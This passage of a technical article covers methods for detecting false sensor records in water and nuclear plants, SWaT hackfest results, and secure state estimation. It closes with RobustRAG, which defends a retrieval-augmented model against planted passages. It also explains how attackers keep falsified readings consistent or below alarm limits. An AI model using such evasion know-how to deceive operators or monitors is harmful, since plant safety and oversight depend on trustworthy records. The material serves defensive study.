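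Real meters have both kinds of error. If each kind contributes half of the variance, the gap reaches about 2.1 standard deviations after a day and hardly grows after that. So extending the record beyond a day adds little unless somebody recalibrates the meters.

Software can learn and remove some of the fixed error. Nijsse and colleagues fitted each tank's level changes to the measured flows, with a constant term to account for the meters' bias and any unmetered losses. If the tank's records normally show 0.6 m³ too little each hour, the program corrects for this, and a new loss of 1 m³ an hour stands out sooner. But if the tank was already leaking, or somebody was already falsifying the records, during the period used for the fit, the constant term includes the resulting gap and the program corrects for that too.

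### Adjusting the records to fit

A plant has many tanks and pipes, and their balances overlap. Data reconciliation, a standard method in chemical engineering, adjusts the measurements as little as possible to make all the balances close at once, then tests whether the adjustments are plausible. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) sets out the mathematics.

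Let y be the list of measurements, V the matrix of their error variances, and C the matrix of balances, so that true values satisfy Cy = 0. The program uses weighted least squares, as a state estimator does, to find the values ŷ that satisfy Cŷ = 0 and lie closest to the measurements. The solution is

ŷ = y − VCᵀ(CVCᵀ)⁻¹Cy

With a single balance, this formula simply divides the gap among the measurements in proportion to their variances. In the tank with the false flat level, it gives these results:

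| Quantity | Record (m³) | Typical error (m³) | Reconciled value (m³) | True value (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 50 | 0.50 | 46.8 | 50 |
| Outflow | 44 | 0.44 | 46.5 | 44 |
| Change in stored water | 0 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 6 |

The reconciled figures balance perfectly but are badly wrong. The level gauge is the most precise instrument, so the program barely adjusts its false record and instead changes the readings of the two accurate flow meters. The method assumes that all errors are small and random. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) warns that systematic errors bias the reconciled values, which is why engineers look for large errors and remove them before reconciling. An agent that receives only reconciled data could get a false level and false flows that agree with it.

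The global test detects the problem by summing the squared, weighted adjustments. The total is like the state estimator's J, with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. The tank's total is 78, above the limit of 3.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The program can calculate this total directly from the gaps in the balances, so it can run the test before adjusting anything.

### Which reading is false?

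The global test detects an error but does not locate it. To locate it, Tamhane and Mah recommend a measurement test, which scores each adjustment the way a state estimator scores its residuals.

This test fails in the single tank because inflow, outflow and level all score 8.8. Tamhane and Mah prove that two readings always tie if they enter the balances in the same proportions, whatever the meters' accuracy. A single balance equation can show that the three readings disagree, but not which one is wrong.

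Suppose the outlet pipe leads to a neighbouring site, where another meter recorded 44 m³ received. The scores of the two meters on that pipe fall to 4.5, while the inflow and the level now score 9.9 each. The outflow record looks sound, but the inflow and level records are still tied.

The inlet pump's state can show whether the level record or the inflow meter is more likely wrong. A running pump delivers roughly its usual flow and a stopped one delivers none, apart from brief transitions. Suppose the pump ran for the whole hour and usually delivers 50 m³ in that time, with a typical error of 5%. The remaining data agree if the program ignores the level record, but if it ignores the inflow meter instead, the pump's expected flow still conflicts with the flat level by 2.4 standard deviations. Even this crude estimate therefore supports the inflow meter over the level record.

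Checks like this need so little computation that the plant's own controllers can run them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes a water-treatment test plant whose controllers compare valve positions with flows, and flows with tank levels.

An energy balance can also check the flow record, using two thermometers and a power meter instead of a flow meter. Suppose the water leaving the tank passes through a heater that supplies 1,000 kW. At 44 m³ an hour, the water warms by about 19.5 °C, but at 50 m³ an hour it would warm by only 17.2 °C. Tamhane and Mah treat energy as one more component to balance at each unit. This makes the calculation nonlinear, because it multiplies each stream's flow by its temperature change. Heat that escapes through the pipe walls can also look like a false reading.

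Balancing each chemical in a mixture can also expose errors that a balance on the total flow misses. One of Tamhane and Mah's examples is a process unit with two streams entering and two leaving. The total flow balances to within 0.6 standard deviations, so a check on the total would find no error. But each stream contains three chemicals in known proportions, which gives three balances. With these, the global test gives 8.5, above its limit of 7.8, and the measurement test flags one incoming and one outgoing stream.

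Even so, the evidence in that example is ambiguous. All three balances pass when tested separately, because the errors in the two suspect streams nearly cancel. If the program leaves out either suspect reading, the remaining three readings agree well, so either suspect reading, or both, could be false. Tamhane and Mah leave the decision to the process engineer, who may know which meter gave trouble last month.

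In Tamhane and Mah's ammonia plant example, adding one rule made the readings fail the global test. Nitrogen and hydrogen react, a separator removes the ammonia, and a splitter sends most of the leftover gas back to the reactor and purges about 2%. Splitting a gas doesn't change its composition, so the recycled and purged gas must contain nitrogen, hydrogen and argon in the same proportions. The readings looked excellent without this rule, when the test gave 0.08, but the same readings gave 15.8 with it, above the limit of 9.5.

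Two hydrogen readings then tied for the highest score, one on the feed and one after the separator. Leaving out either one brought the total down to 0.29. But leaving out the separator reading made the calculated hydrogen flows in five of the plant's pipes negative, which is impossible, while leaving out the feed reading kept all the flows reasonable. This suggests that the feed reading was wrong. It was 89 moles per second, when the plant's other readings implied about 98.

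### Readings that no balance can check

Suppose the first tank has no meter on its outlet. An operator can still calculate the outflow from the other records. 50 m³ came in and the tank gained 6 m³, so 44 m³ must have left. Engineers call an unmeasured quantity observable if the measurements and balances determine it.

But a balance used to calculate the outflow can't also check the level record. If that record falsely shows a constant level, the calculated outflow is 50 m³ instead of 44 m³. The wrong outflow agrees with the false record, so the balance shows no conflict.

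A mass balance can check a reading only if the reading is redundant, meaning that the other measurements would still determine the quantity without its meter. The acidity of the water in the tank, measured by one probe, is not redundant because the balance of inflow, outflow and level does not depend on acidity. An agent that retrieves a false acidity reading can compare it with a plausible range or with earlier readings, but these checks are weak when the false value looks ordinary.

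In a larger plant, it is less obvious which readings are redundant. Tamhane and Mah describe a network of ten units and 16 flows, with meters on only ten of the flows. Their method merges any two units connected by an unmetered pipe, because only the balance around the pair can still be tested. This reduces the ten balances to five. One of the ten metered flows appears in none of the five, so an error in that meter could not cause a conflict. Three of the unmetered flows form a loop, and no calculation can determine the flow around it.

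All of this follows from the plant's layout and the list of meters. Plant engineers could therefore work out, before collecting any data, which records the agent can check and which it has to take on trust. The answer changes whenever a meter fails or maintenance staff open a bypass.

### False records that balance

A balance compares changes, so it cannot detect a level that is wrong by a constant amount. If the recorded level is 2.48 metres and the true level is 3.3 metres, but both rise by 0.30 metres in an hour, the balance closes. The error would have been obvious in the hour it began, because 16 m³ of water would have seemed to disappear. An agent that retrieves only today's records would miss that hour if the error began before today. If a level gauge drifts slowly, the discrepancy in any single hour may be too small to look suspicious.

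A wrong scale is easier to find, and a large, simple movement of water is a much better test of it than a quiet day. Suppose an engineer has entered the tank's height as five metres instead of four, so that every recorded level is 25% too high. During the ordinary hour described above, the recorded rise is 37.5 cm, and the gap is 1.5 m³, or about two standard deviations. But if the operator fills the tank by two metres with the outlet shut, the record shows a rise of 2.5 metres, and the extra 10 m³ is more than 20 standard deviations.

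Records also pass if someone has altered them to agree with each other. If the level record is falsely flat and the outflow record shows 50 m³, the balance closes because both could have been true in the same hour. State estimators also miss such consistent alterations. More balances make a consistent falsehood harder to maintain, but not impossible, since each additional relation ties the false values to further records. When Nijsse and colleagues adjusted corrupted records to satisfy their rules, 38 of 60 batches passed even the larger set of rules. The adjustments sometimes left other signs, such as a flow meter reading of −62 m³ an hour in one batch, which a simple range limit would have rejected.

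Genuine records from another time also pass a mass balance check. Nijsse and colleagues reordered blocks of genuine records, and only the joins between blocks broke the rules, affecting less than 0.4% of the rows. They conclude that detecting this kind of forgery requires cryptographic provenance instead of physical checks.

### Honest records that do not balance

A gap does not prove that a record is false. In the tank example, a leak of 6 m³ an hour would produce the same readings with every meter working properly. The neighbour's receipts and the inlet pump data would match the meters, and the flat level would be true. Arithmetic on these records cannot distinguish a leak from a false level, so someone has to measure the level another way or look for leaked water.

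Unmetered flows cause the same confusion. Water can leave through a hose, a drain or a fire main without being recorded. In a water distribution test network, Nijsse and colleagues found no reliable tank balances because the consumers' demand was not metered. An operator who sets the limits wide enough to cover such flows also makes it easier for false records to pass the check.

Clock errors can also cause false alarms. Suppose the flow records cover 10:00 to 11:00, but the level readings were taken at 10:05 and 11:05 because one clock is wrong. With steady flows, this makes no difference. But if the inlet pump stopped at 11:00 while water kept leaving, the level readings show a gain of 1.8 m³ instead of 6 m³. The gap is about six standard deviations, although every meter was accurate. A program can avoid most of these false alarms by skipping periods when pumps start or stop, or by checking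 whether a small shift in time closes the balance.

Compression in the historian can also widen the gap. If it distorts the change in level by 8 cm, the resulting error in this tank is 1.6 m³, more than two standard deviations. Limits that suit the original readings may be too tight for an agent that uses the archive.

### How nuclear plants account for their material

Nuclear inspectors have tested declared records against balances for decades. Under international safeguards agreements, plants must account for their uranium and plutonium so that inspectors can detect whether any has gone to make weapons. The IAEA, the international agency that carries out the inspections, defines the basic quantity in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary:

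MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock people measured at the end. The calculation is the same as for the tank, with uranium in place of water.

Where a plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Where the material is a powder or a liquid, inspectors expect some gap. They compare it with a standard deviation that combines the measurement errors of all four terms. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty that each type of plant should achieve, as a share of the material it handles:

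| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% |
| Scrap storage | 4% |
| Waste storage | 25% |

These values date from the 1970s and rest on operating experience. The individual measurements also have agreed targets, which plant laboratories, inspectors and national authorities revise together, according to ESARDA (2023), the European association for safeguards research. This arrangement would be a good model for an ordinary plant that wanted limits for its own balances, because the people being checked do not choose the tolerance alone.

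The tank's uncertainty of 0.68 m³ is 1.4% of its inflow, which is not much worse than the uncertainty at a plutonium reprocessing plant. But if a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1% would be 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. A yearly balance alone could not reveal an 8-kilogram loss at such a plant.

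Inspectors therefore check the arithmetic, but they also weigh and sample material themselves and watch how the operator calibrates instruments. The IAEA also adds up the gaps from successive periods and compares each site's shipments with the receiving site's records. If the sender's figure for a drum is 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, the difference goes into the accounts as a separate entry. Inspectors may visit several plants at about the same time so that plants can't lend each other material and have it counted twice.

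At some fuel plants, the operator also sends daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at random and at short notice. The figures are already on file when the inspectors start measuring, so the operator cannot easily change them to match what the inspectors find. The inspectors can then use their measurements to check whether the filed figures are accurate.

### When the balance was right and the gauge was wrong

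In 2005, this kind of accounting revealed a leak that instruments had missed at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England that dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid. A pipe feeding a weighing tank had broken, and about 83,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid, containing around 20 tonnes of uranium, had collected on the floor of a sealed steel-lined cell. Nobody was hurt. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that the gauge in the cell's sump, the low point where leaks collect, was still within its normal range when a camera found the liquid.

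Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* attributes the false reading to a stuck float, while the earlier US bulletin attributes it to a wrongly set air flow. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres when staff reset the instrument. The temperature in the cell had also been rising, but operators did not normally monitor it.

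The material accounts compared what had entered the plant with what came out. In the summer of 2004, the difference was 0.59%, slightly outside the normal margin of ±0.45%, according to Modern Power Systems' report on the company's inquiry. In March 2005 it was 3%. A second, independent check confirmed the figure, but staff attributed the difference to the complexity of the calculation and kept working. In mid-April it reached 3.9% and, a day later, 9%, and the plant shut down within days.

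According to the US Department of Energy, staff at every level believed that a loss of this size was impossible and that the paperwork had to be wrong. They also had some reason to distrust the sump gauge, which had produced more than 100 spurious alarms in nine months. Nobody acted on samples from the cell that contained uranium. Livens and Bodel describe one from August 2004 with 50 grams of uranium per litre, which a calculation error could not explain.

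The accounts were also slow to produce. Livens and Bodel note that the figures could take more than a month after a processing campaign ended, and that nobody had designed them for monitoring the plant. The tank calculation needs only four readings and could run every minute, but over one minute the error in the level reading would exceed any plausible change. A calculation over an hour would have flagged the flat level long before the tank overflowed, provided that someone had decided beforehand how to handle a discrepancy that looked like a paperwork error.

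## How well have physical checks caught attacks in test plants?

Researchers can't safely test mass-balance checks by attacking a working waterworks, so most of the evidence comes from small test plants. The best known is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), which opened at the Singapore University of Technology and Design in 2015 and purifies about 19 litres of water a minute. Water passes from a raw water tank through chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to storage. Each of the plant's six stages has its own controllers, and the plant has 42 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) in total.

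### Two kinds of invariant

A physical invariant is a relation among measurements that must hold if the physics and the equipment are as described. Adepu and Mathur used two kinds of invariant at SWaT.

State-dependent invariants apply only while equipment is in a particular state. When the inlet valve of the raw water tank is open, for example, the flow meter beside it must show a flow. When the pressure across the ultrafiltration membranes is too high, the pump that feeds them must be off. The pump rule describes how engineers programmed the plant, so a breach means that something is wrong even though the rule is not a law of nature.

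State-agnostic invariants apply all the time. Each tank has one, a mass balance, and the software raises an alarm when the average gap between predicted and reported levels exceeds a limit found by experiment.

### What happened when outsiders attacked

In 2016 and 2017, the university held hackfests, contests in which invited teams from companies and universities attacked SWaT while other teams tried to detect them. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (Antonioli, Ghaeini and colleagues, 2017) describes the first event. The attackers received documentation on the plant and its defences beforehand. They had concrete goals, and their scores depended partly on how many defences they triggered.

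In 2016, Adepu and Mathur's checks detected 10 of 18 successful attacks. Six of the eight missed attacks did not disturb the process while the researchers were observing it. One of these only blanked an operator's screen. The other two were missed because the rules did not cover the membrane-cleaning system or the water's chemistry.

For 2017, the researchers added rules and ran a second copy of the checks on data from the historian. The two copies used identical rules but gave different results:

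| Target of the attack | Attacks | Detected in the controllers | Detected from historian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves, pumps, pressure, tank levels and dosing | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Data in the historian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Values on operators' screens | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Controllers and their communications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Units connecting sensors to controllers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 24 |

The checks in the controllers missed all three attacks on the historian because the altered values never passed through the controllers. An agent that reads stored history therefore needs checks on the stored data, even if the plant already checks its live readings.

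Both copies missed the attacks on the connecting units, which lasted only a few seconds. During that time the controllers kept using the last values they had received, so nothing broke a rule. Adepu and Mathur think longer interruptions would probably have caused an alarm.

Some teams in the contest played outside criminals, and others played insiders, who could touch the equipment. The published lists show that in 2017 the checks on historian data detected all 17 outsider attacks but only 7 of the 14 insider attacks.

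Adepu and Mathur report no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 event. During the contests, however, the judges recorded only attacks that achieved their aim, so nobody knows how many alarms at other times were false. One of the plant's valves sometimes opens too slowly and sets off the checks, but the researchers do not count this as a false alarm because the fault is real.

Before the hackfests, the researchers tested the checks with 37 attacks of their own and detected 33, or 89%. Across both hackfests, the checks in the controllers detected 31 of 49 attacks, or 63%. The hackfest attacks were different, and some were outside what the checks were meant to detect, but the drop is still a good reason to be careful with results from researchers who design both the attacks and the defence.

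### Where the rules come from

Adepu and Mathur worked out their rules by hand from the plant's design. An engineer can explain why each rule holds, and a broken rule points to a particular valve or tank. But a commercial plant may have hundreds of devices, and writing rules for all of them would take a long time.

Software can instead search records of normal operation for relations that nearly always hold. Zhu, Ding and colleagues, in *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems*, use association rule mining, which looks for conditions that regularly occur together. This saves work, but a mined rule may reflect how the plant happened to run during the sampled weeks rather than a physical necessity.

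Some mining methods also turn each continuous reading into a few categories, such as "high" and "low", to keep the search manageable. Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *INVARLLM*, criticise an influential 2019 method for this, because coarse rules let an attacker change a reading without breaking them. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University also consider this conversion a practical weakness of industrial attack detection, according to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*.

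Abshari and colleagues gave the documentation for SWaT to five language models, which proposed 80 different relations without seeing any measurements. One was that the rate of change of the raw water tank's level depends on the inflow and outflow. The models left the coefficients blank. The researchers then used a statistical test to measure how strongly the two sides of each equation were related in the plant's data, and kept 38 relations.

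The statistical test protects against relations that a language model has invented, but it can also reject sound physics. When the researchers repeated the exercise for WADI, a related test plant that distributes water to simulated consumers, the test rejected a proposed balance between a tank's level and two flow meters. The reason may be the unmetered demand that also caused Nijsse and colleagues' tank balances to fail there. At SWaT, the test accepted a rule that a chemical reading is proportional to a flow, but this relation may be only a coincidence of normal operation.

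INVARLLM detects attacks by refitting the coefficients within a moving window of 10 to 65 minutes. If an attack begins inside the window, no single set of coefficients fits both the true and the false readings, and the error jumps. The method raised an alarm during 29 of SWaT's 36 recorded attacks and 13 of WADI's 15. But the error falls again once the whole window lies inside an attack. One attack at SWaT lasted about ten hours, and the alarms came near its start and end. An agent that retrieved readings from the middle would have found no alarm attached to them.

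### Checking records before a detector learns from them

Nijsse and colleagues designed their screening of training records for use in federated learning, in which several plants train a shared attack detector without exchanging their measurements. Each plant trains the detector on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the detector. A plant with false records can therefore teach the shared detector to treat an attack as normal. Their defence, physics-attested federated learning, excludes a plant's contribution if more than 1% of the rows in its records break a rule.

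The rules come from data and are of two types, tank balances and pump-flow rules. A pump-flow rule compares a pump's state with the measured flow. The researchers tested both types on attacks recorded at SWaT. One attack violated the pump-flow rule because the main pump was off but a standby pump kept the water moving. Another violated the tank balance because the tank's reported level fell while the metered flows showed it filling.

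Five such rules covered 12 of 35 recorded attacks, and nine rules covered 20. The larger set included a balance that exposed the ten-hour attack, during which water drained between stages. But the researchers relaxed their criteria for accepting rules after the smaller set missed that attack, so the improvement is partly due to hindsight. At WADI, the rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks. At HAI, a test plant with a boiler and a steam turbine, the software found no pump-flow rules and only three weak balances, and every batch of records passed the checks.

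The table compares the results at SWaT:

| Source of the rules | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Design, the researchers' own attacks (Adepu and Mathur) | 37 | 33 |
| Design, both hackfests, checks in the controllers (Adepu and Mathur) | 49 | 31 |
| Data, five rules (Nijsse and colleagues) | 35 | 12 |
| Data, nine rules (Nijsse and colleagues) | 35 | 20 |
| Language models and statistics (Abshari and colleagues) | 36 | 29 |

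These figures do not show which source of rules is best, because the hackfest attacks differed from the recorded ones and the studies counted detections differently. Abshari and colleagues counted an attack as detected if any alarm overlapped it, while Nijsse and colleagues required violations in more than 1% of the attack's rows. Nijsse and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit in which mined rules flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The missed attacks affected stages without meters or stayed within normal variation.

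Even partial coverage helped protect the shared detector. In simulations, three of ten plants trained on replayed attack data, which made the detector worse at recognizing those attacks. With nine rules, the check prevented an average of 78% of this loss across five ways of combining the plants' contributions. With five rules, the attackers did less damage because they adjusted their data to fit the rules, but the check made no significant difference beyond that.

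A plant can also prove cryptographically that its records pass the check without revealing them. The proof takes about 12 seconds and covers a sample of rows from the records the plant submits. It does not show that the plant trained its model on those records.

### Attackers who hide their tracks

The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL) was a contest based on a simulated city water network with seven tanks and 11 pumps. Its data cover a year of hourly records and 14 attacks. In some of the attacks, the attacker also altered the recorded readings to hide what was happening.

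Nijsse and colleagues used the BATADAL data to test how much an attacker gains by knowing the rules. Their ten mined rules rejected all six batches of records that contained replayed attacks. After the simulated attackers adjusted the readings to satisfy the rules, all six batches passed. At SWaT, the rules still rejected some adjusted batches.

Another test combined invariant rules with neural networks that predict normal readings. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, assumed an insider with complete knowledge of the neural network. The attacks reduced the network's accuracy at SWaT and WADI by more than 50% on average without setting off the rule checks. The rules still made evasion harder, since earlier methods that ignored them had limited success. Retraining the network on manipulated data helped little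 unless the manipulation was large.

### Why good scores may not carry over to real plants

SWaT's public dataset contains seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. About 12% of the readings in those four days come from attacks. If a detector flagged 80% of attack readings and 1% of normal ones, about 92% of the readings it flagged in those four days would come from attacks. In a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, less than 1% of the readings it flagged would come from attacks.

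Normal operation also changes. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure of error to five detectors and set limits that the error exceeded on only 1% of normal training readings. In SWaT's later recording, the error exceeded the limit on 78% to 80% of normal readings for four of the detectors, and on 1.3% for the fifth, which derives a model of the process from normal operation.

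Part of the change at SWaT came from drift in the chemical analysers. Nijsse and colleagues found that these had drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings, because reagents ran low and probes became dirty. Leaving the analysers out greatly improved their detector, but meant that it no longer monitored the water's chemistry.

Updating a detector's picture of normal operation can make attacks harder to distinguish from normal operation. This happened in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset that Shi and colleagues tried, though sometimes only slightly. A long attack can become part of what the detector treats as normal.

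The way detections are counted can affect results as much as the detector does. INVARLLM detected 29 of 36 attacks with no false alarms, counting whole attacks and whole alarms. Counted reading by reading, 43% of the readings it flagged came from attacks, and it flagged 22% of all attack readings. Abshari and colleagues then counted the entire ten-hour attack as detected and ignored alarms that continued shortly after an attack, which raised these figures to 99% and 76%, respectively. An operator may reasonably care most about getting one alarm per attack, but the reading-by-reading figures are more relevant to an agent that must decide whether a particular stored reading is sound.

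A detector's average score can also hide its failure to catch particular attacks. In Nijsse and colleagues' study, simulated attackers trained the shared detector to overlook chosen attacks, and its overall F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, did not fall.

Results on other test plants are often worse. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, found that detectors performed systematically worse on WADI than on SWaT. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports an F1 score of 58% on WADI, which was still the second-best among the methods it compared. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the metric and the test procedure. A utility therefore can't choose a detector by its published score alone.

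New attacks are also hard to detect, as the hackfests showed. Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, repeatedly generated new attacks on a simulated chemical plant and a robotic arm, and retrained their detector on the ones it misclassified. The retrained detector identified 89 of 103 test attacks on the chemical plant and 38 of 44 on the arm, where its detection rate was nearly three times that of the best existing method they tried. These attacks also came from the researchers' own software, so an outside team might evade the detector more often.

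### How wrong can an undetected reading be?

Counting detections treats a missed error of one centimetre the same as one of two metres. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed instead measuring how much harm an attacker could do without causing an alarm, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They found that many published detection methods did little to limit this harm. They also plotted the largest undetected deviation against the average time between false alarms, for tests that judge each reading separately and tests that keep a running total.

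The tank with a floor area of 20 m² and a level gauge accurate to about 5 mm illustrates the difference. Suppose software predicts the level one minute ahead from the last reported level and the metered flows, and raises an alarm if the next reported level is more than 3 cm from the prediction. If it judges each minute separately, it gives about one false alarm a month. But an error that grows by just under 3 cm a minute stays within the limit at every check, so the reported level could be wrong by almost 1.8 metres after an hour.

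A running total is much stricter. Suppose the software adds up the gaps, subtracts an allowance of 0.15 cm each minute for meter error, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5 cm. Ordinary meter error would rarely set off the alarm. The largest error that could build up unnoticed in an hour is about 60 × 0.15 + 5 = 14 cm.

An operator can use such a limit to judge whether a record is good enough for a particular decision. If the gauge on the four-metre tank shows 2.48 metres and the operator wants to add another metre of water, that leaves a margin of 52 cm. The running total keeps the possible error below that margin for about five hours after someone last confirmed the level by hand, if the flow readings are true.

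## How many independent sources are needed?

Suppose a water tank has two level gauges, and one shows 2.48 metres while the other shows 3.30. At least one must be wrong, but the operator can't tell which from these two readings alone. If a third gauge shows 3.29 metres, the operator can reject the first reading, provided that no more than one gauge is wrong.

If up to s sources could be false, an operator needs s + 1 sources to detect a problem and 2s + 1 to correct it by majority vote. With s + 1 sources, at least one is accurate and will disagree with any false ones, and with 2s + 1, the accurate ones are always a majority. To guard against two false gauges, an operator therefore needs three gauges to detect a problem and five to correct it. Since accurate gauges rarely agree to the last digit, software can take the middle reading instead of a majority vote. If no more than s of 2s + 1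 gauges are false, the middle reading is either accurate or lies between two accurate ones.

Few plants have five gauges on one tank. They usually have different kinds of instruments whose readings depend on one another, so counting the independent sources takes more care.

### Instruments that measure different things

In a simple example, an upper tank drains a tenth of its water each minute into a lower tank of the same size. If the levels start at 2.00 metres in the upper tank and 1.00 in the lower one, a gauge on the lower tank will read 1.00, 1.20 and 1.38 metres over the first two minutes. The first rise of 0.20 metres is a tenth of the upper tank's starting level, which must therefore have been 2.00 metres. Readings from the lower tank are thus enough to work out both levels, but readings from the upper tank aren't, because they don't depend on how much water was in the lower one.

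Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that, in systems like this that change over time, software can correct s false sensors if and only if the state can still be determined after any 2s sensors are removed. Detection is easier, because software can detect s false sensors if the state can still be determined after any s sensors are removed (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015, *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*).

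For the two tanks, the rule gives these results:

| Gauges on the upper tank | Gauges on the lower tank | False gauges that software can always detect | False gauges that software can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Three gauges on the lower tank are better than five spread over both. Suppose the upper tank has three gauges and the lower tank has two, one of which reads half a metre too high. That gauge shows 1.50, 1.70 and 1.88 metres, while the accurate one shows 1.00, 1.20 and 1.38. Both rise by the right amount, so the readings from all three upper gauges are consistent with either.

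Removing 2s sensors, and not just s, is necessary because an attacker can exploit any ambiguity. Suppose removing some set of four sensors leaves the state uncertain because two different states would produce the same readings on all the others. If two of the four sensors show the readings for one state and two show the readings for the other, either pair could be false. In a five-sensor example from Mishra and colleagues, one sensor's reading fits both states, two support one state and two support the other, so no calculation can determine which state is correct.

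Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give an equivalent condition. They describe the plant by

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

where x(t) is the state, A describes how it changes from one step to the next, and C converts it into the sensor readings y(t). The list e(t) holds the false changes and is zero for every honest sensor. Let z be the difference between two possible starting states. Software can correct q false sensors from N rounds of readings if and only if, for every z other than zero,

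|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᴺ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here "supp" is the set of sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at that step, and the bars denote the number of sensors in the combined set. If the two states differ only in the level of the lower tank, the upper gauges always read the same in both, so only the lower gauges are counted. The same condition defines an error-correcting code, which protects a message by ensuring that any two valid messages differ in enough places.

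No plant can correct its readings once half or more of its sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can correct for any number below half, but "almost all" refers to systems whose matrices have no special structure. Real plants have a lot of structure, since water doesn't flow uphill and many pieces of equipment have no effect on one another. The ordinary arrangement with three upper gauges and two lower ones is an exception to the theorem.

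An engineer therefore has to check the actual plant. Testing the 780 possible pairs of sensors is enough to show whether software could correct one false sensor out of 40. Finding the largest number of false sensors that software could correct may require testing nearly every subset, and 40 sensors have about a trillion subsets. Fawzi and colleagues think a much faster general method is very unlikely to exist. Identifying the false sensors from the readings is also a hard search in general, so Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster approximation that sometimes corrects fewer errors.

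These results assume that the model is exact and that the same sensors stay false throughout. If the pipe between the tanks is partly blocked and only 8% of the water drains each minute, honest gauges will seem to contradict each other. The basic condition also ignores measurement noise. Mishra and colleagues allow for noise by looking for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent over a long period with an estimate calculated from that group. An attacker can still hide small changes in the noise. But given enough readings, the estimate's average error will be almost no larger than if the operator had known which sensors were false and had to use the least informative set of honest ones.

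### Protecting some of the meters

The counts above assume that the operator doesn't know which sensors might be false. The problem changes if an attacker can't reach some of them. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that false data can pass a grid's residual tests if they equal Hc, the change in the readings that a real change c in the state would cause. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) shows which meters a utility would have to protect to prevent this.

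Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. The attacker can't alter those readings, so the false data must leave them unchanged, which requires

H_P c = 0

If the protected meters can determine the whole state by themselves, the only solution is c = 0, and the attacker can no longer shift the estimate without affecting the residuals. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are state variables. On Liu, Ning and Reiter's 300-bus test grid, a utility would need to protect 300 of the 1,122 meters, or about 27%. Even an attacker who controlled all the others could not then produce a perfectly consistent false state.

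The choice of meters matters as much as the number. Consider three buses, A, B and C, with a line between each pair. If A is the reference bus, only the voltage angles at B and C are unknown, so two protected meters could be enough. Meters on lines A–B and A–C determine both angles. But two meters at opposite ends of line A–B measure the same flow, so they leave the angle at C unprotected.

This is probably the most useful result in this area for a transmission utility, because it identifies which meters to protect. But it relies on the linear model and on a correct record of which lines are in service. Small false changes can still be indistinguishable from noise, especially if the protected meters are imprecise. Protected meters can also break, and with only the minimum number, the utility cannot check their readings against one another, so a fault in one could look like an attack on the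 other meters.

Distribution grids often can't meet the requirement. The network that Mamudi and colleagues used has fewer real measurements than state variables, so even if the utility protected every meter, the state estimate would still depend partly on assumed demand.

### Voting on retrieved documents

A retrieval-augmented agent normally reads all its retrieved passages together, so one false passage can influence how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), prevents this by asking the model the same question separately for each passage and then combining the answers.

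For multiple-choice questions, the method combines the passages' answers by simple vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages and an attacker has planted one of them. If six of the nine genuine passages lead to the answer "closed" and three to "open", the planted passage can at most narrow the vote to six to four, whatever it contains. If the genuine votes were five to four, the planted passage could force a tie. The method guarantees an answer only if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

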